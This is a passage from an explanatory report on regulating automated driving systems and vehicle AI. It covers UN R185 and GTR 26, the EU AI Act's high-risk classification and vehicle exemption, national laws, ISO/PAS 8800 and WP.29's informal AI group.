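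In September 2026, the UK pointed out that R185 has no specific provisions for assessing some of its requirements. Assessors are likely to fall back on standards they know in such cases.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation also objects to an absolute rule in the draft of GTR 26 that an ADS's driving behaviour must not cause collisions. It wants US law to use a standard of unreasonable risk instead, which it says would fit better with frameworks such as ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

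### The standards named in the new rules and guidance

Summaries of R185 and of GTR 26, the latter in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), do not include following an ISO standard among the manufacturer's main duties. The influence of standards is easier to see in the vocabulary. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation notes that many core definitions in the draft GTR match those in existing standards, such as ISO 26262 and two versions of the scale of driving automation, SAE J3016 and ISO/SAE PAS 22736.

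The interpretation document for R185 and GTR 26 refers to standards more directly. Its draft includes "References for Implementation" under the paragraph on a manufacturer's safety policy. These references included two Chinese standards in square brackets, which mark text that governments have not settled. The two were GB/T 34590 on functional safety and GB/T 43267 on SOTIF, the Chinese counterparts of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. A change request discussed in July 2026 proposed removing the brackets. Another proposed adding several documents on measuring ADS safety, including some from SAE.

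As with R155, such references are recommendations at most. The May 2026 draft supported implementation "without introducing new obligations", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

The guidance is not final either. GRVA submitted it to the WP.29 session of 16–20 November 2026, and adoption is planned for March 2027. R185 could therefore be in force for some weeks before authorities have agreed guidance on how to apply it. On 15 October, governments also held the first in a series of workshops on applying the new rules.

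### EU and national rules

The EU had rules for driverless vehicles before R185. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), last amended in March 2026, covers the type approval of ADS in "fully automated vehicles". Manufacturers must document the safety of the ADS and their safety management, and they can use work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as evidence. The EU will probably add R185 to its type-approval rules, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's overview written before the vote.

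Under Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving and its 2022 ordinance, the KBA grants an operating permit for the vehicle, and an authority designated by the federal state separately approves the operating area. Evidence based on the ISO standards can support the vehicle permit, but it is much less useful for approving the area, for example when judging whether a driverless bus can cope with a particular junction.

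In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles under which automated vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act creates a system of authorisation and enforcement but leaves most technical detail to later rules. It does not require manufacturers to follow ISO 26262 or ISO 21448. The law firm Shoosmiths expects international standards to play a central role in the later rules (*UN automated driving regulation*). The ISO standards are therefore a sensible basis for preparing evidence for now, but manufacturers cannot assume that they will be sufficient.

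The United States has no federal safety standard specifically for ADS. NHTSA has instead published voluntary guidance, which encourages companies to use standards from bodies such as ISO and SAE. In July 2026, it began work on an update that may include chapters on safety management systems and safety cases. Comments are open until 31 July 2027, so final guidance is unlikely before then.

Turning GTR 26 into binding US law would be harder. Federal safety standards must be objective. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported the adoption of GTR 26, but argues that requirements for a company's internal processes do not fit self-certification. It suggests putting documentation and reporting duties in a different kind of federal regulation.

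China may give these standards a stronger role. In June 2026, its industry ministry was drafting mandatory national standards for ADS with more detailed technical requirements than GTR 26, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The mandatory standards will cover Level 3 systems, which sometimes need a driver to take over, and Level 4 systems, which do not. GB/T 34590 and GB/T 43267 are only recommended standards, as the "T" indicates, but they would become binding to the extent that a mandatory standard required manufacturers to follow them.

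## AI in vehicles: the EU AI Act, type-approval law and ISO/PAS 8800

The EU AI Act sets rules for AI across the economy. Its main safety requirements, in Articles 8 to 15, are for "high-risk" AI systems. A neural network that detects pedestrians for a car's emergency brakes is high-risk under the Act, but those requirements do not apply to it directly. The European Commission is supposed to work them into vehicle law, but it has no deadline.

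### Why a pedestrian detector is high-risk

Under Article 6(1), an AI system built into a product is high-risk if it is a safety component of that product and the product both is covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I and needs a third-party conformity assessment. In such an assessment, someone other than the manufacturer checks the product before sale.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) rewrote the Act's definition of a safety component in Article 3(14). A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The pedestrian detector qualifies on both grounds, because its purpose is to prevent collisions and a malfunction could make the car hit someone or brake hard for no reason. Type approval involves a check by an authority, so the car meets the second condition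 too.

New paragraphs in Article 6 exclude AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A manufacturer therefore could not avoid the classification by selling the detector as a comfort feature. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the same law, an AI system is not a safety component merely because it is part of a regulated product.

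### What the exemption leaves in place

Annex I of the AI Act has two sections. Makers of the products in Section A, such as toys and lifts, must meet the Act's high-risk requirements as well as the law on their product. Section B lists laws on vehicles, aircraft, ships and railways. Under Article 2(2), almost none of the Act applies to high-risk AI in these products.

Article 6(1) still applies, so the detector remains classified as high-risk. Article 60a, on road testing, and Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other EU laws, also apply. Articles 57 to 59 cover regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out AI under an authority's supervision. These articles apply only to the extent that vehicle law has incorporated the Act's requirements for high-risk AI.

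The legal duties of the detector's maker therefore come from type-approval law. The maker does not have to document its training data under Article 10 of the AI Act or design for human oversight under Article 14.

An in-car voice assistant that plays music and finds restaurants is not a safety component, so it is not high-risk under Article 6(1) and the exemption does not cover it. The ordinary rules of the Act apply. Its provider must make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. If the assistant generates speech or text, the provider may also have to mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable way. Providers of assistants on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty.

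An assistant that infers the driver's emotions from their voice would be high-risk under Article 6(2), which the vehicle exemption does not cover. Its provider would have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements from 2 December 2027.

The boundary can produce odd results. If the manufacturer lets the assistant control the headlights, and a mistake could leave the driver without lights at night, the assistant may be a safety component, which would bring it under the exemption. Read literally, Article 2(2) would then free its provider even from the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI.

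### How the requirements are meant to reach vehicle law

A single sentence, which the AI Act inserts into several EU product laws, links the Act to type-approval law. The version in the European Commission's *Article 107* amends Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the EU's framework law on type approval. It requires the Commission to take Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act "into account" when adopting delegated acts on AI safety components under Article 5(3) of the framework law. Delegated acts are detailed rules that the Commission adopts under powers granted by a law.

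The European Commission's *Article 109* contains the same duty for implementing acts under Article 11 of Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, which deals with automated vehicles. One such act is Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which sets the EU's rules on fully automated vehicles. Article 11 does not cover emergency braking in an ordinary car, so Article 107 matters more for the pedestrian detector.

"Taken into account" is weak wording. The Commission must consider the requirements and should be able to explain how it did so, but it does not have to copy them. The duty arises only when the Commission adopts an act, so nothing changes for carmakers if it adopts none on AI safety components.

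Articles 102 to 110 have applied since 27 July 2026, so the Commission is already under this duty. It last amended the rules on fully automated vehicles in March 2026, before the duty began. The high-risk rules for Annex I products apply from 2 August 2028, but that date has little direct effect on vehicles because of the exemption.

The EU made a firmer arrangement for machinery. The 2026 amendments moved the EU's machinery law from Section A to Section B, which would have removed machines such as AI-controlled robots from the Act's direct requirements. To avoid a gap, the EU told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery law.

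| | Machinery | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Must the Commission adopt rules on AI? | Yes | No, but it has duties if it does |
| AI Act requirements concerned | Articles 8 to 15, plus quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting | Articles 8 to 15 |
| Strength of the duty | The new rules must ensure that the requirements "are reflected" | The requirements must be "taken into account" |
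| Deadline | The new rules must apply by 2 August 2028 | None |
| Standards in the meantime | Harmonised standards under the AI Act give a presumption of conformity | No such provision |

The closest thing to a timetable for vehicles is the statement in recital 27 of the amending law that the laws in Section B are expected to incorporate the requirements "in due course". Recitals explain a law but do not impose duties. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a draft or a timetable for vehicles.

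One possible reason for the difference is that much of EU vehicle law consists of UN Regulations, which the EU cannot change alone. If the Commission wrote its own requirements for AI in cars, manufacturers could face different rules in the EU and in the dozens of other countries that recognise UN approvals.

### Road testing under Article 60a

The 2026 amendments also let member states allow high-risk AI in Section B products to be tested under real-world conditions, including on public roads. A member state must first adopt a framework for such tests and notify the Commission. The manufacturer must agree a testing plan with the national authority. Authorities have to cooperate and remove practical obstacles, for example to the use of public infrastructure.

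Many of the safeguards in Article 60a come from Article 60, which covers tests of other high-risk AI. They include a six-month limit, with one extension of up to six months, and the informed consent of participants. They do not include Article 60's condition that the AI's decisions can be reversed, which would be hard to meet for actions such as braking.

The tests are meant to check whether the AI conforms to Articles 8 to 15, even though those articles do not yet bind vehicle manufacturers. A carmaker could use the tests to prepare for future requirements, and the results could help the Commission write those requirements. Existing vehicle law on testing still applies, except where it would prevent the tests that Article 60a is meant to enable. Countries could easily disagree about when that exception applies.

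### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

Until the Commission acts, ISO/PAS 8800 is the most detailed source on how to make a pedestrian detector safe. It covers an AI system from its first requirements to its use on the road.

The manufacturer first turns a safety goal for the vehicle into **AI safety requirements** that engineers can test on the model. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 18 metres to stop if the system takes half a second to react and the car brakes at 9 m/s². The detector must therefore recognise a pedestrian at least that far away.

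The requirement needs to cover sequences of images, not just set a maximum error rate per image. If the detector missed a pedestrian in 1% of images and its errors were independent, it would miss the same person five times in a row only once in 10 billion cases. But someone in a dark coat at night looks much the same from one image to the next, so a detector that misses them once will probably miss them again.

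The manufacturer then manages its data through a **dataset life cycle**, from requirements and design to collection, verification, validation and maintenance. The requirements might include images of children, wheelchair users and people with umbrellas, in daylight, darkness and rain. Engineers check that the images meet the requirements and are labelled correctly, and they keep the test images separate from the training images.

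Engineers verify the model first, then the complete system in the car. When the detector makes mistakes, they look for the cause, such as a lack of images of children. They can then collect more data, change the model or add another safeguard, such as a radar that detects people the camera misses.

The results support an **assurance argument** that the AI is safe enough for its task. This argument has the same structure as the safety case required by R185, so a manufacturer can use it as one part of that case. After sale, **monitoring** should show whether the argument still holds. For instance, if a new kind of electric scooter becomes popular, the detector may miss its riders because it was never trained to recognise them.

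ISO/PAS 8800 does not set a minimum detection rate or size of dataset. The manufacturer chooses these and has to justify them.

### How it compares with the AI Act

| AI Act | Closest part of ISO/PAS 8800 | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | AI safety requirements and safety analysis | Risks to fundamental rights |
| Article 10, data | Dataset life cycle | Discrimination that does not affect safety; rules on sensitive personal data |
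| Article 11, technical documentation | Assurance argument and supporting documents | The Act's own list of required contents |
| Article 12, automatic logs | Monitoring during operation | A legal duty to keep logs |
| Article 13, information for users | Documented limits and assumptions | The Act's full list of instructions for the organisation using the AI |
| Article 14, human oversight | Human action as one possible safety measure | Oversight to protect fundamental rights |
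| Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Verification and validation | Most of cybersecurity, which falls under ISO/SAE 21434 |

The AI Act and ISO/PAS 8800 overlap most on data and robustness. The largest gap is fundamental rights, because ISO/PAS 8800 is concerned with safety. For example, a camera that monitors the driver could be safe but collect more personal data than it needs.

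ISO/PAS 8800 and the AI Act each partly address systems that perform worse for some groups of people. Suppose a manufacturer requires its detector to find 99.9% of pedestrians, and one pedestrian in ten is a child. If the detector finds 99.95% of adults and 99.5% of children, it passes with an average just over 99.9%, yet it misses children ten times as often as adults. A careful user of ISO/PAS 8800 would notice that children are at particular risk and set a separate target for them. Article 10 of the AI Act addresses the problem more directly by requiring providers to examine their data for biases that could affect health and safety or lead to discrimination.

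### Whether any regulator accepts ISO/PAS 8800

No approval authority appears to have formally accepted ISO/PAS 8800 as evidence for type approval. R155 and R157 do not list it among the standards that assessors should know. A manufacturer may still submit work based on it, but cannot assume that an authority will find that work convincing.

ISO/PAS 8800 appears in the working papers of an informal group on AI under WP.29. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an April 2026 catalogue lists 23 risks of AI in vehicles, such as poisoned training data and too little testing, and links them to ISO/PAS 8800 and other sources. The industry associations OICA and CLEPA also refer to the standard in their list of 14 risks. The group's August draft of a reference document draws on ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. These papers show that governments and industry consider ISO/PAS 8800 relevant, but they are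 drafts and none of them requires authorities to accept it.

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act could in theory give vehicle standards a stronger role. A new passage in Article 40(2) requires the Commission to ask the European standards bodies for documents that help companies comply with the AI Act and the laws in Annex I together. These may include harmonised standards, which give a presumption of conformity. The passage refers to all of Annex I, so its wording covers vehicles.

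It is unlikely to change much for carmakers by itself. Articles 8 to 15 do not apply directly to their AI, so carmakers gain little from being presumed to comply with those articles. Under Recital 21, the new documents are expected to build on harmonised standards already cited under the AI Act and, where relevant, under the product laws, but type approval makes little use of such standards. A European body would also have to adopt ISO/PAS 8800 first.

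A future Commission act on AI in vehicles could remove the main obstacle by citing a standard or creating its own presumption of conformity. The temporary rule for machinery could serve as a model.

### WP.29's work on AI

The UK and Germany proposed the informal group on AI in March 2025. According to UNECE's *AI* (2025), manufacturers were already presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions, while approval authorities and technical services "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how companies develop it. The two countries also warned that general AI laws might not suit the car industry. The EU supported the proposal but insisted that the group's work should not rule out binding requirements later.

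The group first planned to write guidance on best practice. Under revised terms adopted in March 2026, it is instead preparing a reference document with guiding questions and answers, according to UNECE's *AI informal group*. Sweden supported the change but said that governments would eventually have to clarify how authorities should assess AI. The document was unfinished in June, when the group asked for another year, according to UNECE's *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2026). It is now due at WP.29 in June 2027, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

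Members disagree about how far the document should go. Germany and Japan proposed recommended requirements for datasets, test thresholds and checks throughout a vehicle's life. OICA and CLEPA wanted the table of risk management practices to list only the names of standards. They also suggested removing the separate entry on systematic differences in performance (the problem in the example of the children) in favour of a neighbouring entry. The American Automotive Policy Council, which represents US carmakers, wanted neutral language that would not pre-empt regulatory decisions.

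### Does vehicle AI need its own rules?

One argument for technology-neutral rules is that a pedestrian is hurt just as badly whether a neural network or ordinary code caused the car's mistake. R185 already requires automated vehicles to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. Another argument is that rules for a particular technology must define it, and the definition may soon be out of date. The AI group's April draft defined AI-based systems as "connectionist systems" trained by machine learning, essentially neural networks. A manufacturer using another kind of machine learning might argue that rules based on this definition did not apply to it.

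In January 2026, Canada encouraged experts to engage with industry and not to consider regulation "mature enough", according to UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA* (2026).

One argument for AI-specific rules is that a neural network's mistakes are hard to trace. An engineer can find the line of ordinary code that caused a mistake, but a neural network has no line that defines a pedestrian. Tests also cover only a tiny share of the scenes the network will encounter. An assessor therefore needs to know what data the manufacturer used and what changed when it retrained the model. The recitals of the European Union's 2026 amendments similarly describe bias, unpredictable behaviour and a lack of transparency as risks inherent to AI, which the AI Act addresses in addition to existing product law.

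These arguments can be partly reconciled, because the required level of safety can be the same for every technology even if the evidence needed to show it differs. For example, the detector that misses too many children could pass a neutral test based on averages, but asking about its data would reveal the problem.

In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that manufacturers have an AI management system, alongside those they already need for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. The proposal would not set technical requirements for AI. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the system would cover data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring on the road. The proposal refers to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/IEC 42001, the general standard for AI management systems.

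The Dutch approach would avoid separate test procedures for each AI product and new approvals when manufacturers update their models. Avoiding new approvals is the riskier of the two, because retraining a detector to recognise cyclists at night can make it worse at recognising children by day. This problem is known as catastrophic forgetting, and Canada has asked the AI group to include it among its risks. If nobody outside the company checks the new model, safety depends on how thoroughly the company tests it, and an audit of the company's processes gives only indirect evidence of that.

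### End-to-end driving

Both approaches are harder to apply to "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task, from interpreting the sensor data to deciding what the car should do. At a meeting in Sydney in October 2026, Japan presented a plan for dealing with them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan sees advantages in such systems because they can respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on expensive high-definition maps. However, it is hard to see why they make a decision, to reproduce their behaviour or to find the cause of an accident.

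In a conventional system, the pedestrian detector is a separate part with its own output, so engineers can check whether it detected a person. An end-to-end system may have no such part. If the car fails to brake, it may be unclear whether the model failed to detect the pedestrian or detected them and responded wrongly. ISO/PAS 8800 is also harder to apply to an end-to-end system without a separate detector, because the manufacturer can't set a requirement for the detector alone. It would have to set requirements for the behaviour of the whole model, or design the model to output what it has detected.

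Japan suggests identifying and then discussing the main issues, including whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, before considering amendments. This could happen in the second phase of work on R185 and GTR 26, which is due to include at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts due by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Since R185 should enter into force in January 2027, authorities may have to assess end-to-end systems for a year or more before any requirements written specifically for them apply.
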